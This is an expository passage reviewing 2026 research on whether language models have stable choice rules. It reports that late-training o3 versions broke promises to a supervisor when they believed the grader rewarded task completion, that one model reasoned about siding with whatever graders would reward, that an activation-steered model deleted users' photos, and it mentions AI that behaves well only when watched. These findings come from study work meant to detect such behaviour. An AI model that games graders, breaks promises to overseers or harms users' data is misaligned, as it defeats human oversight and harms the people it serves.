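To detect an AI that behaves well only when watched, Suleymanov suggests comparing its compliance in the laboratory with its compliance in ordinary use. The comparison allows compliance to differ between the two settings but requires it to be constant across menus within each.

### Do language models have stable choice rules?

Language models supply many of the comparisons that train reward models, so even a developer who only wants to learn what people prefer has reason to care whether the language models' choices are stable. Reward models aren't always stable either. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines cases in which rewording two answers reverses a reward model's preference, although the meaning and people's preference stay the same.

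Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven language models made very consistent choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or funding different policies. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted, on average, 94.4% of the rest of that model's choices.

The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. If the rankings described what motivated the models, they should have done better work for outcomes they ranked higher. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

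The tasks left room for improvement. When the researchers directly urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, so the models didn't ignore the consequences.

The choice rule stayed fixed for choices between outcomes, but this finding limits what an observer can infer from it. Someone who measured a model's preferences with a questionnaire could not assume that the same preferences would guide its work.

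A more drastic change comes from altering a model's internal activity. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) identified a pattern of activity that distinguishes sentences about pain from similar sentences. They added this pattern to models while the models chose between two buttons. In one test, a model with 32 billion parameters could delete the user's photos or press a switch that did nothing. It never deleted the photos without the added pattern, but did so 75% of the time with it and 13% with a random pattern of the same strength. Its accuracy on factual questions barely changed.

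Tagliabue and colleagues do not interpret these choices as a preference for harm, although an observer who saw only the choices might. They base this on the model's answers when asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without the added pattern, the model always gave opposite answers. With it, the model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts.

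These results contradict the assumption that one distortion class covers every internal state of the model. The menu and the instructions stayed the same, but the choices changed in a way that a ranking of outcomes doesn't seem to describe. The researchers had to intervene directly to produce this effect. When they instead gave the model 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated it, the conversations activated the same pattern naturally, but the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials.

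Ordinary training can change a model's choices too. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever earns a high score behave identically when the *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs, rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while the developer's leadership valued honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

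They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
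| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the models' choices of programming style also moved towards the grader's supposed preferences as training went on, though this shift was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

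Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified the right target, but on three of four tests its results suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty.

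The late version's choices depended not only on its training but also on what it believed the grader would reward. An observer could account for the effect of training by studying each version separately, but this doesn't remove the effect of beliefs about the grader, because the observer's test can itself look like something a grader will score. When the researchers stated the grader's and the users' preferences in a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. On any menu where it expects graders to reward siding with users, it makes the same choices as a model that follows users for their own sake.
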